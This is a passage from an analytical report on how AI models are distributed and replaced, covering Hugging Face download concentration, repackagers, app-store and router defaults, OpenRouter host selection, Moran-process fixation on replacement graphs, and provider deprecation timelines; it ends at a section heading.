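lmstudio-community, the largest developer in the table, trains no models of its own but converts other people's for LM Studio, a program that runs models on a personal computer. comfy does the same for ComfyUI, an image-generation program, and mlx-community does it for Apple's MLX software. Longpre and colleagues put the three groups' combined share at over 22%, and their shares in the table add up to 24.4%.

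These groups have grown as models have become larger. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, which suggests that most users still had modest computers. Quantisation compresses models, which helps larger ones run on such computers. Among the most popular models, quantised versions rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

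A repackager can therefore affect which models spread without building any. Suppose a laboratory releases a good model that is slightly too large for a typical laptop. If lmstudio-community compresses it, LM Studio's users can try it the same day. Otherwise, many of them may never run it. In a replacement graph, the repackager would be a step between the laboratory and the user's slot, although download counts don't measure how often a model fails to get past it.

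Repackaging also makes it harder to tell who is dominant. Longpre and colleagues sometimes trace a repackaged model back to the original and credit its downloads to the original developer. If all of lmstudio-community's downloads were of Qwen models, crediting them this way would raise Qwen's share in the table to 21%, and the effective number of developers would be at most 16. If the downloads were spread thinly over dozens of small laboratories, the number could be close to 50. Neither case is realistic, but together they show how much measured concentration depends on who gets credit for repackaged models.

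The same applies to models. At least four of the ten most downloaded models were converted copies, including a version of Alibaba's video generator Wan 2.1 for ComfyUI. DeepSeek-R1's 2.8% share covers only the files that DeepSeek uploaded itself. Even if every download from the three repackagers had been a copy of DeepSeek-R1, which is impossible because comfy publishes image and video models, its share would have been about 27%. Other people's copies could add to that, but the evidence still falls far short of showing that one model runs everywhere.

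### From downloads to use

Longpre and colleagues accept that downloads don't directly measure deployments, requests or revenue, and treat them as a rough sign of relative attention and reuse. A student who downloads six models and deletes them the same evening adds six times as much to the totals as a hospital that downloads one model and uses it on a thousand patients a day for three years.

The gap between downloads and use can be very large. *The ATOM Report* (2026) ranks Meta second among developers of open language models by cumulative downloads, with 476 million, although its share of the text processed on inference platforms (services that run models for customers) fell from 37.4% to zero between January and August 2025. A cumulative count can only go up, so it cannot show that Meta's models were losing slots.

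Hugging Face Spaces, which are hosted web applications where people can try models, provide some evidence that is closer to actual use. A Space that runs a model is a deployment slot, though often a small one. Osborne and colleagues found in 2024 that a minority of models, made by a handful of companies, were widely used across Spaces. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) counts more than a million Spaces and about 2.56 million models. Only a small fraction of the models are linked to any Space, and the top 10% of those linked models have 79.8% of the links.

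These links are incomplete, since most Spaces don't list their models or datasets in a form that researchers can collect automatically. Counting them also gives a popular demonstration and an abandoned one the same weight. Still, both studies suggest that use on the hub is concentrated in a small part of its catalogue. But a small part of 2.56 million models could still include hundreds of competitors. Similarly, no single open model exceeded 25% of open-model traffic on the router OpenRouter in late 2025, according to *State of AI* (2026).

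Neither downloads nor links record what a model replaced. When DeepSeek's share of downloads rises, its models may be replacing Meta's in existing applications, or they may be going into applications that had no model before.

### One channel, many models

One hub can handle nearly all downloads of open models even if no single model accounts for a large share of them. If Hugging Face handled 95% of these downloads, the HHI for hubs would be above 0.9, while the HHI for the models on it would still be below 0.01.

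The 95% figure is only an illustration. Longpre and colleagues call Hugging Face the primary global platform for open models, but their logs come only from that site. The logs don't count people in China, for instance, who get the same models from ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba.

A newcomer has to beat a dominant model, but a dominant channel affects the conditions under which all models compete. Its owner decides who may upload, which models appear first in a search and which ones to remove. Those decisions could favour cheap models over careful ones, or the reverse, even if the HHI for models stayed below 0.01.

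Who owns Hugging Face therefore matters even though no model dominates the site. Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Huang has promised that it will remain open to every model builder, that developers will choose their own models and cloud providers, and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to build on it. He made no promise about how the site would rank or recommend models.

Nvidia would have a reason to care about Hugging Face's rankings. It has released more than 500 models there and describes itself as the site's largest contributor of open models and data, yet it wasn't among the ten most downloaded developers in the year to August 2025. Nothing suggests that Nvidia plans to promote its own models, but as the owner it could do so without breaking its pledges about hardware.

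The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department routinely asks companies about proposed mergers, so its questions don't mean it will try to stop this one.

The sale had not gone through by 4 December 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said recent changes in Nvidia's leadership had not derailed it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved it.

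## How do app stores and API routers steer the choice of model?

Someone who asks a question in a phone app rarely picks the model that answers it. Apple or Google approved the app for its store and decides how high it ranks in search results. The app's developer, or the company behind the phone's built-in assistant, sets the default model. If requests go through an API router, the router may choose a model for each one, and may also choose which of several companies runs that model.

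These four choices affect a replacement graph differently. An app that Apple rejects never becomes a slot on an iPhone. A new default changes the model in existing slots, sometimes millions at once. A router that picks models can put a variant in a slot for one request and remove it for the next. The choice of host usually changes only who gets paid, but some hosts run a compressed version of a model that performs worse than the original.

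### Admission and ranking in app stores

Apple reviews every app before listing it in the App Store, and in most countries iPhone owners have no other practical way to install one. Google reviews apps for its Play store too, but Android lets people install apps from elsewhere.

Neither company normally chooses the model inside somebody else's app. Most large models run on servers, so the app's developer can change the model without going through review again.

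Ranking affects how many people use a slot. If Apple moved a tutoring app from 40th place to first, the app's model might gain a million users without gaining a slot. This would not change the state of the Moran process, because every slot has equal weight in it.

Rankings matter more directly for an app such as ChatGPT or Grok, whose developer also makes the model. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that Apple's rankings favoured ChatGPT and that the use of ChatGPT in Siri, Apple's voice assistant, shut out rivals. Apple denied any bias. The lawsuit doesn't show that Apple manipulated its rankings, but Apple did have a business partnership with OpenAI, whose app it was ranking.

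Competition authorities have examined this power over apps in general. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Apple and Google "strategic market status" in mobile platforms, which lets the regulator set rules for how they treat developers. Its concerns included an unpredictable app review process and inconsistent search rankings. The status depends on entrenched market power and doesn't require wrongdoing. The decision supports the claim that the two companies could steer people towards particular AI apps, but it isn't evidence that they have.

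### Who sets the default

The company that owns a phone's operating system also chooses the model behind the built-in assistant. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its own models, including those behind a new version of Siri, on Google's Gemini models. An agreement like this can change the default on a very large number of phones without any owner choosing Gemini over a rival. GitHub's change to Copilot's base model worked similarly on a smaller scale.

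A model can also gain users when other companies put it in their apps. *State of AI* found that programming often made up more than 80% of the use of xAI's models on OpenRouter. In late November 2025, the share of roleplay and academic work suddenly grew, around the time some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free. The study concludes that the giveaway probably brought in many non-developers. People who got the model through these apps didn't need to compare it with others first.

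A default can include more than one model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT's default became a router that chose between a quick model and a slower one that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI said the router chose based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI also kept training the router on people's behaviour, including when they switched models by hand and which answers they preferred.

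A few days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the daily share of users who used a reasoning model had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Curiosity about the new release may explain some of the increase, but hardly any free users had used reasoning models when they had to select them. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching free users automatically, which made the quick model their default again. The router had only switched users between OpenAI's own models, never to a competitor's.

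### What developers choose for themselves

OpenRouter gives its customers, mostly developers, access to hundreds of models through one API. Most requests name a particular model, so OpenRouter's records reflect deliberate choice better than a count of ChatGPT users would.

*State of AI*, by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The researchers had about two years of records, covering billions of requests, and focused on the 13 months to November 2025. They could see which model a customer had used, who hosted it and how much text went in and out, but not the text itself. To find out what people used the models for, they relied on automatic labels for about 0.25% of requests, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount.

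Proprietary models from outside China handled 70% of tokens on average. Open models from China averaged 13.0%, and open models from elsewhere 13.7%. The share handled by open models from China rose from a low of 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

Among developers of open models, DeepSeek was far ahead, with 14.4 trillion of the 33.8 trillion tokens handled by the ten largest. The HHI for those ten is about 0.24, equivalent to roughly four developers with equal shares, compared with 18 to 22 for downloads from Hugging Face. Part of the difference arises because the token figure leaves out developers below tenth place, and part because OpenRouter lists a model under its developer whichever company hosts it, while Hugging Face's figures mostly credit whoever uploaded the file. Token counts also give more weight to heavily used models, and there may be fewer of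 those than of heavily downloaded ones.

No single model kept its lead for long. In the first half of 2025, two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, together had over half of all open-model use, but by the end of the year five to seven models had substantial shares. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, went from no traffic to a significant amount in one quarter. The researchers take this as a sign that switching is easy. That is true on OpenRouter, where a developer only has to change the model's name in the request, but switching would be harder for a bank that has spent six months testing one provider's model.

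Price was only weakly related to how much people used a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 55 times as much per token as IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro and got roughly 8,000 times as much use. Across all the models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. These are comparisons between different models, so they can't show how much more people would use a model if its price fell. Better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which would hide much of the effect of price.

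Both organisations behind the study had a financial interest in its conclusion that developers will probably keep using many models. OpenRouter sells access to many models, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in OpenRouter. The sample is also self-selected, because a company that is happy with OpenAI alone has little reason to use a router. OpenRouter's data could therefore show a varied market even if most companies used a single provider.

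In their section on limitations, the researchers describe the OpenRouter data as a partial view that leaves out enterprise use elsewhere and models that people run on their own machines. This is more convincing than the researchers' description of OpenRouter as a "representative lens" on how people use language models. A few heavy customers can also move the totals, because a customer who sends a billion tokens a day counts as much as a thousand who send a million each. The researchers accept that large enterprise accounts may have influenced particular segments.

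### Who stays with a model

The study also grouped customers by the month in which they first used a model and measured how many used it again in later months. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in month five. Customers who started later left faster. Among GPT-4o mini customers, only those who started at its launch in July 2024 stayed in substantial numbers, and no monthly group did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick.

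The researchers call this the Cinderella "glass slipper" effect. They argue that a new model sometimes solves a problem that no earlier model could. Developers with that problem build their systems around the model and then have little reason to leave. Developers who arrive later don't have such a problem, so they keep trying other models.

The timing of releases could produce some of the same pattern. Claude 4.5 Sonnet quickly gained users from the end of September 2025. Someone who adopted Claude 4 Sonnet in May had four months before its successor appeared, while someone who adopted it in September had a few weeks at most. Even if both liked the model equally, the September customer would seem to abandon it sooner.

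Retention also overstates how firmly a model holds its slots. A customer who uses the model even once in a given month counts as active, so a developer who moves 99% of an app's traffic to Gemini and keeps Claude for one weekly report is still a Claude user. Customers also return after leaving, as some of DeepSeek's did after two or three months. The researchers think these customers had tried the alternatives and preferred DeepSeek.

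If every customer were equally likely to leave at any time, losing 60% over five months would mean losing about 17% of the remaining customers each month. The study instead describes rapid losses in most groups and stable retention in a few. A newcomer's chances therefore depend a good deal on whose slot it is trying to take. The basic Moran process does not capture this because it removes individuals at random.

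### OpenRouter in October 2026

The study's data are already a small part of recorded usage. OpenRouter reports that the ten most used models handled about 438 trillion tokens in the 30 days to late October 2026, more than four times as many as the whole study covered.

Open models also account for a growing share of use. Tunguz (2026), an investor, put their share at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models in a recent week, compared with about a third of all tokens in late 2025. The newer figure leaves out the many small models that the rankings don't name, but that probably doesn't explain such a large change. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that developers are replacing expensive models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks, and that the use of Chinese models rose sevenfold between March and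 August.

In the week beginning 19 October, DeepSeek had 26.5% of requests, OpenAI 18.5% and Anthropic 5.5%. The three largest developers together had 65%. The HHI was about 0.16, equivalent to about six developers with equal shares. These are shares of requests, so a one-line question and a request to check an entire codebase count equally. They don't measure how many people use a model or how much they spend.

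The rankings also show one version of a model partway through replacing another. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model of the month. A revised version dated 17 October went from about 7 trillion tokens in one week to 35 trillion in the next, while the older version fell from about 29 trillion to 17 trillion. The older version's loss of 12 trillion can account for less than half of the newer version's gain of 28 trillion. The rest must have come from other models, new applications or customers sending more text, but the totals don't show which.

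The model Space Bunny Alpha, whose developer is listed only as "stealth", ranked third for the month. Customers put 47 trillion tokens through it, many presumably without knowing who made it. By the final week it had dropped out of the top ten. Two of the top ten models that week were listed as free, and use of one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, had risen more than tenfold in seven days.

### When software picks the model

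Developers can let OpenRouter choose a model by requesting its Auto Router instead of naming one. OpenRouter used at least three different rules to make this choice in 2026, one of them in an experimental version.

In June the router used software from a company called NotDiamond, which chose a model for each prompt. OpenRouter gave customers a dial from 0, for the most capable model, to 10, for the cheapest, and set it to 7 unless they changed it. By August an experimental version relied on data about which models OpenRouter's customers used for each kind of task, according to OpenRouter's *Auto Router*. By late November, OpenRouter described a new process:

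1. Remove any models that the customer has ruled out or that can't handle the request.
2. Have a small, fast model rate the request on eleven points, such as how hard it is and whether a bigger model would help.
3. Weigh that rating against current prices and benchmark results, then pick a model and decide how much reasoning it should do.
4. Pick a host for the model.
5. Later in the conversation, take account of what has happened so far, such as repeated errors.

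Under the August rule, the router could choose a model because it was popular. If the router had picked models in proportion to their use, it would have resembled the Moran process, in which a variant with ten slots is ten times as likely to be copied as an equally fit variant with one. If it had always picked the most popular model for the task, it would never have picked a better model with few users. The November criteria don't include popularity. OpenRouter assesses new models as they come out, so a new model could in principle receive requests on its first day.

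Within a conversation, the November version tends to keep the current model. A model stores its work on the text so far, and a replacement has to process all of that text again, which costs money. The router therefore switches only when the expected gain outweighs that cost, for example because the task has changed or the current model keeps making the same mistake.

OpenRouter has a financial interest in what its router picks. It says it adds no charge for routing, but Sacra puts its general fee at about 5% of what customers spend, so it earns more from more expensive requests. The router's new default policy costs more per task than the old one, and OpenRouter says the higher cost allows it to pick from a wider range of models. Nothing suggests that the fee influenced this change. Customers can choose a cheaper policy, and OpenRouter publishes the scores and costs of its routers next to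 those of single models, so customers can check whether spending more improves the results.

Companies can also run their own router. LiteLLM's adaptive router tracks which model does best at each type of request, such as code or writing, and its owner sets how much quality should count against cost. The sample configuration gives quality a weight of 0.7. A model's relative fitness would then depend partly on the weight the owner chose.

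Routers also switch models after errors. According to OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*, a customer can list several models in order of preference, and by default the router tries the next one after any error. The error can be an outage, a conversation too long for the model, or a request blocked by a moderation filter. In one example, the backup for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is MythoMax, a small open model. If Claude works again a second later, the next request goes to Claude. Treating each switch as the end of one model and the start of another would fill the record with replacements that lasted for one answer.

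### When software picks the host

Several companies may host the same open model at different prices. According to OpenRouter's documentation as of October 2026, its router by default gives priority to hosts that have had no significant outage in the last 30 seconds. Among the cheapest of these, it picks one at random, with each host's chance inversely proportional to the square of its price. The other hosts serve as backups.

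Suppose three reliable hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. Their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, which add up to 49/36. Each host's chance of getting the request is its weight divided by that total.

| Host | Price per million tokens | Weight | Chance of getting the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 1 | 73% |
| B | $2 | 1/4 | 18% |
| C | $3 | 1/9 | 8% |

In OpenRouter's own version of this example, host B has recently had some outages, so OpenRouter tries it last. A gets the request nine times out of ten, and C gets it otherwise.

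Price matters much more in the choice between hosts than when developers choose between models. If host C lowered its price by 10%, to $2.70, its chance of getting a request would rise by about a fifth, from 8.2% to 9.9%. If it undercut A by charging 90 cents, its chance would be about 50%. This makes sense when every host sells the same thing, because the customer loses nothing by choosing the cheapest.

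But some hosts run more heavily quantised versions of a model, which OpenRouter acknowledges can perform worse than the same model elsewhere. Quantisation makes a model cheaper to run, so a host that quantises more heavily can charge less. The inverse-square rule, which doesn't account for the quality of the answers, would then send that host most of the requests. Customers can exclude a host or require a particular level of precision, but only if they know about the problem. If a quantised model counts as a separate variant, choosing a host also means choosing between variants, and the cheaper variant has a large advantage.

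OpenRouter treats requests differently when the model has to use tools, for instance to search a database or book a flight. Since March 2026 it has ranked hosts for these requests by speed, by how often their tool calls work and by benchmark scores (Oliva, 2026, *Auto Exacto*). It updates the ranking about every five minutes. An earlier version, which sent requests to hosts OpenRouter had picked by hand, raised scores on two tests of tool use by 10% to 20%.

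The benchmark part of this works as a minimum standard. OpenRouter sets the minimum at two standard deviations below the median score of a model's hosts over roughly the first 21 days of testing. If the median is 80% and the standard deviation is 3 points, a host moves down the list when its score falls below 74%. Hosts that score 79% and 85% both pass. In June, OpenRouter said it still put cheaper hosts first within each tier of quality, so a host had a reason to stay above the minimum but less reason to score far above it.

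The rule for ordinary requests may have changed since October. By the end of November, OpenRouter described its default as a balance between a host's measured price and its speed and reliability, and did not mention the inverse square. Under such a rule, a slow host that charges $1 could lose requests to a fast one that charges $2.

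## Is the network a star, a funnel or a one-way broadcast?

The network's shape depends on how a model is distributed. A hub such as Hugging Face is closest to the well-mixed case, because any slot can copy from its shared pool. A closed assistant is nearly a one-way broadcast. Open models that pass through repackagers form part of a funnel, but the edge from the innermost slot back to the outside is weak or missing.

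### Catalogues and defaults

The centre of a star holds one variant at a time, and a variant in one outer slot can spread to another outer slot only by taking over the centre first. Hugging Face differs from such a centre because it lists millions of models at once, and a hospital that downloads one leaves the others in place.

The hub is closer to the well-mixed case, because any slot can copy any model whose owner has published it. But in the Moran process, variants that already hold many slots are more likely to be copied, whereas the hub lists each model once, however many users it has. The two match only if developers tend to choose what others already use, which download counts encourage.

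A variant that loses its last slot in the Moran process cannot return, but its files remain on the hub, and somebody may install it again a year later. If each published file counted as a slot that nobody else could overwrite, the hub would have millions of sources. Lieberman and colleagues showed that the fixation probability is zero on a graph with more than one source, because no source can displace another.

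A model can also be widely listed but little used. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, analysed requests from late 2025 on AI Ping, their company's service for routing requests between hosts. A fair number of hosts offered Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but it got little traffic. In a replacement graph, those listings would be edges with very low weights.

A default, such as GitHub's base model for Copilot, is much closer to the centre of a star. An alias such as "latest" works similarly. The provider always points it to the newest version, so applications that request it get the new model without code changes.

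An alias has more control than the centre of a star. In the birth-death process, the centre fills one outer slot at a time, and the outer slots can hold different variants in the meantime. When a provider redirects an alias, every application that uses it switches at once. Those applications always run the same variant, so they count as one slot. If 900 of 1,000 applications follow the same alias and the other 100 each name a fixed version, the population has 101 slots.

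### Does anything flow back?

Users of open models can send variants back, much as the outer slots of a star do, by fine-tuning a model and uploading the result for others to install. The variant then returns to the pool, but it reaches the laboratory that made the original only if the laboratory replaces its own release with the user's version.

Users of a closed assistant can't upload a variant. A company may be able to fine-tune a closed model through the provider's API, but other customers can't normally copy the result, so the company's slot has no outgoing edges.

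Closed assistants send feedback data back to the company, such as the user behaviour OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's router. This feedback affects which new variants appear at the source, but it adds no edge to the replacement graph. Suppose a million people use the same model and 10,000 of them complain that its answers are too long. The company may train the next model to write shorter answers, but it hasn't copied a variant from any of those users, because they all had the same one.

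Copilot is an intermediate case. Customers could select GPT-5.3-Codex from a menu before GitHub made it the default. If GitHub's code-survival data came from those customers, the model's performance in outer slots helped it reach the centre. That would be a return edge, but GitHub controls it and only models already on the menu can use it.

### The one-way case

Suppose a new variant is equally likely to appear in any of the N slots of a one-way broadcast.

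A new variant appears at the source with probability 1/N. If it does, nothing can overwrite it there, and each copy that leaves the source puts it in another slot. No other variant can retake those slots, because only the source supplies them, so the new variant takes over every slot with probability 1.

With probability (N − 1)/N, it appears somewhere else. It can't reach the source, which will eventually overwrite it, so its chance of taking over is 0. Adding the two cases gives

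**fixation probability = (1/N) × 1 + [(N − 1)/N] × 0 = 1/N.**

The result doesn't depend on the variant's fitness, r. Fitness affects only the speed of the takeover, because a fitter variant at the source is copied more often. The same argument applies to a chain in which each slot supplies the next, and to any other graph with a single source that can reach every slot.

With 100 slots, every newcomer has a 1% chance. In a well-mixed population, a variant with a 10% advantage would have about a 9% chance, and one with a 10% disadvantage would have almost none.

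AI companies don't introduce new models at random places in the network. If every new model starts at the source, every one takes over, regardless of how readily users would have adopted it. The main competition between models then happens before release, when the company chooses which one to put out.

That earlier competition can be part of the graph too. Suppose five slots inside a company compete as a well-mixed population and supply 995 slots outside. A newcomer that appears at random in one of the 1,000 slots has a 0.5% chance of starting inside the company. If its fitness is 1.1, the Moran formula then gives it a 24% chance of winning there, so its overall chance is 0.12%. A variant with no advantage has a 0.1% chance. The 10% advantage therefore raises the newcomer's chance by only a fifth, compared with about ninetyfold in a well-mixed population of 1,000 slots.

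In practice, several companies supply models, and none is likely to replace its own with a competitor's. Each company is a separate source, so no variant can take over the whole market. The fixation probability stays at zero even if the companies' shares change a great deal, so it doesn't measure those changes.

### Weak return edges

In networks between the star and the one-way broadcast, variants can return to the centre, but less easily than they leave it. In *Directionality of contact networks suppresses selection pressure in evolutionary dynamics*, Masuda (2008) studied how such imbalances affect selection.

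He examined all 1,047,008 networks of six slots in which every slot can reach every other, directly or through other slots. The new variant had a fitness of 4. Two variants can occupy six slots in 64 arrangements, and in two of these, one variant already holds every slot. Each of the other 62 gives an equation relating its fixation probability to those of the arrangements one step away, and solving the equations together gives the exact probabilities.

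Masuda used five update rules, including birth-death, death-birth and link dynamics. Link dynamics picks a link with probability proportional to its weight times the fitness of the variant at its start, then copies that variant to the link's end. The table gives the average fixation probability across all the networks and across only those whose links all run both ways. The well-mixed figures come from the formulas for each rule.

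| Update rule | Well-mixed | Two-way links only | All networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.742 |
| Death-birth | 0.626 | 0.537 | 0.481 |
| Link dynamics | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.709 |

One-way links lowered the average under all three rules. They also lowered it under Masuda's other two rules, in which fitness affects which variant dies, and in his simulations of larger networks averaging ten links per slot.

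The average effect is small under birth-death updating, and some networks with one-way links are still amplifiers. Hindersin and Traulsen likewise found some amplifiers among 500 random directed networks under birth-death updating, but none under death-birth updating. These averages also weight every possible network equally, but people don't design AI platforms by drawing links at random.

Masuda's formula for a star, which he derived for link dynamics, is more useful here because the return edges can differ in strength from the outward ones. Under ordinary birth-death updating, the return edge can't be weak, because an outer slot has only one edge and so sends all its copies to the centre.

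The next table applies the formula to a star of 100 slots. The outward edges have a weight of 1, and the newcomer is equally likely to start in any slot.

| Weight of each return edge | Fixation probability, r = 1.1 | Fixation probability, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.000000001 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.000003 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The star behaves like a well-mixed population when its edges are equally strong. It becomes an amplifier if the return edges are stronger and a suppressor if they are weaker. With no return edges, the formula reduces to 1/N.

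Return edges have to be fairly strong to make much difference. If users' variants reach the centre a tenth as easily as the centre's variants reach users, a variant with a 10% advantage has a 2% chance of taking over, down from 9%, while one with a 10% disadvantage becomes about a thousand times more likely to take over. A platform that occasionally adopts a user's model would still be much closer to a broadcast than to an amplifying star.

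### A funnel with a missing edge

*Amplifiers for the Moran Process* (Galanis, Göbel and colleagues, 2015) defines the funnel exactly. A small one might have eight slots in its outer layer, four in the next, two in the next and one in the centre. Each slot outside the centre supplies every slot in the next layer inwards, and the centre supplies all eight outer slots.

For open models, the outer layer could be developers, and the next layer the repackagers who convert their models. The innermost slot could be the model that a program for running AI on a laptop suggests to new users. To complete the funnel, developers would have to replace the models they had been working with by adopting the suggested one.

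A hobbyist looking for a popular model to fine-tune might do this, but a laboratory that trains its own models has little reason to. Compressed copies may also have no further models built from them, as in the Granite 3.1 family, but that is only one family, and it shows descent rather than replacement.

Including users doesn't make the network a funnel either. They far outnumber repackagers, so the network widens again after it narrows. Most users never upload a model, so their slots have no outgoing edges. If several developers also never adopt anyone else's model, each is a separate source and the fixation probability falls to zero.

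With the missing edge added, the funnel could be a strong amplifier. *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* also cites simulations of funnels with three layers and up to about 1,600 slots, in which the fixation probability was close to 1 − 1/r³. For a variant with a 10% advantage, that probability is about 25%, compared with 9% in a well-mixed population.

Galanis and colleagues gave the first rigorous proof that some graphs make fixation almost certain for any advantageous variant as the population size, N, grows. They used a new graph, the megastar, in which the variant's chance of dying out falls roughly as 1/√N. In funnels, that chance falls more slowly than any fixed power of N, so even a complete funnel would need to be very large to make fixation nearly certain.

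### Two small graphs

A minimal graph for an open model has four slots: a laboratory's current release, the version a repackager features, a hobbyist's computer and a clinic's app.

| Edge | What happens | Data needed to estimate its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory → repackager | The repackager converts the new release and features it | Conversion records, including which model it featured before |
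| Laboratory → hobbyist | The hobbyist installs the original release | The hobbyist's model before and after the download |
| Repackager → clinic | The clinic installs the compressed version | Installation records from the program that runs it |
| Hobbyist → repackager | The repackager converts and features the hobbyist's fine-tune | The same conversion records, with the source of each model |
| Hobbyist → laboratory (weak or missing) | The laboratory replaces its release with the hobbyist's version | The laboratory's release history, with the parent of each model |

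The clinic uploads nothing, so it has no outgoing edges. If the edge from the hobbyist to the laboratory is missing, the laboratory is the only source, and a new variant that appears at a randomly chosen node has a 1/4 chance of taking over, whatever its fitness. The hobbyist's version might spread to the repackager and the clinic, but the laboratory could overwrite it at every step.

If that edge exists, whichever variant takes over both the laboratory's slot and the hobbyist's will eventually spread to the other two slots. Masuda also worked out the two-slot case under link dynamics. A variant with r = 2 that starts in one of the two slots at random takes over both with probability 0.67 if the edges are equally strong, 0.56 if the return edge has a tenth of the weight, and 0.5 if the return edge is missing.

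For a closed assistant, the slots could be the company's candidate for its next release, the public default, an ordinary user's account, and an application set to use a fixed version.

| Edge | What happens | Data needed to estimate its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate → default | The company releases the candidate | Release dates and the share of accounts switched |
| Default → account | The user gets the new default | The model that each account used each day |
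| Default → fixed-version application | The developer changes the model's name in the code | API records for each customer before and after the change |
| Account → candidate (not a replacement edge) | The company trains on feedback | Records of which feedback went into training |

The candidate is the only source here, so the fixation probability is again 1/4. The feedback in the last row doesn't change that, however much the company collects.

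Both graphs leave out competing suppliers. If the clinic could switch to another laboratory's model, or the application to another company's API, each alternative supplier would add a source and at least one more edge.

### What is known about the weights

Platforms mostly publish totals rather than the records listed above, so the evidence on edge weights is indirect.

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected daily usage data for 249 models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025 and checked whether use of existing models fell when a new one came out.

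When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly fell, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B showed no obvious change. This suggests a strong edge from Anthropic's new release to slots that already ran its previous model, and weak edges to the rest. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users quickly, but use of the models Fradkin compared them with did not fall at the same time. He concludes that those releases expanded the market, which would mean new slots in a replacement graph.

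The data don't rule out replacement, though. OpenRouter's total traffic grew from around 50 billion to more than 250 billion tokens a day during the period. A model could have lost half its slots to Gemini without a visible fall in use if its remaining customers sent twice as much text. Fradkin also had to assume that nothing else affected demand around each release, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at first had only a free version with usage limits.

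Fradkin found that popular applications used several models at once. Users of the coding tools Cline and Roo Code relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek and others heavily. Neither tool should therefore be treated as a single slot.

Old versions can also keep their slots long after a successor appears. Li and colleagues found that in late 2025 DeepSeek-V3/R1 still received 32% of requests among the 16 model families they compared, the largest share and more than the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen2.5-72B also remained in use after later Qwen releases. Li and colleagues suggest that developers keep a version that has already passed their tests. If so, the edges from new releases to those slots would be weak.

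Their figures are aggregated over a single quarter, so they can't show how quickly one variant replaces another in a slot. Li and colleagues say a stronger claim would require usage data aligned with release dates, records that follow groups of customers from one version to the next, or survival analysis.

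## How are deployed models retired and replaced?

A developer who prefers an old version of a closed model can keep using it only while the provider runs it. When a provider announces that it will withdraw a model, the announcement is called a deprecation. The model keeps answering requests until its retirement date, after which every request fails. An open model has no retirement date in this sense, because its creator can't switch off files that other people have downloaded.

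### From active to retired

OpenAI labels each model in its API as active, deprecated or shutdown. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* adds a legacy stage for models that still work but no longer get updates. Microsoft Foundry, a cloud catalogue, has five stages, starting with a preview that may still change. Microsoft sets the retirement date of a finished model on the day it launches. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest date each model might be retired, and Google announces the exact date later.

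| Provider | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, and as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Microsoft Foundry | Retirement normally 18 months after launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before, or 30 days for previews |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models |
| Google | No fixed period |

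A specialised variant is a version for one purpose, such as OpenAI's Codex models for programming.

A model in Foundry closes to new customers after 12 months. Microsoft chooses the model's official replacement only three to four months before retirement, because a better one might appear after an earlier choice. Microsoft doesn't extend retirement dates.

Microsoft uses "deprecated" differently in its documentation and its API, which can mislead anyone who collects this data automatically. In the documentation, a deprecated model still works. The API lists that model as "Deprecating" and uses "Deprecated" for models that are no longer available.

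OpenAI hasn't always given its minimum notice. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would leave the API on 14 January 2027, three months later. These look like generally available models, which should get six months. OpenAI allows itself to give shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it listed no reason here. About two weeks earlier, it had given GPT-5.3-Codex six months' notice, twice the minimum for a Codex variant.

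Anthropic now gives little more than its minimum notice before retiring a model. Users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 got about six months' notice in 2025, but every retirement Anthropic announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones.

Google's preview models can be short-lived. The company released Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 18 November 2025 and shut it down on 9 March 2026, less than four months later.

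### How long models last

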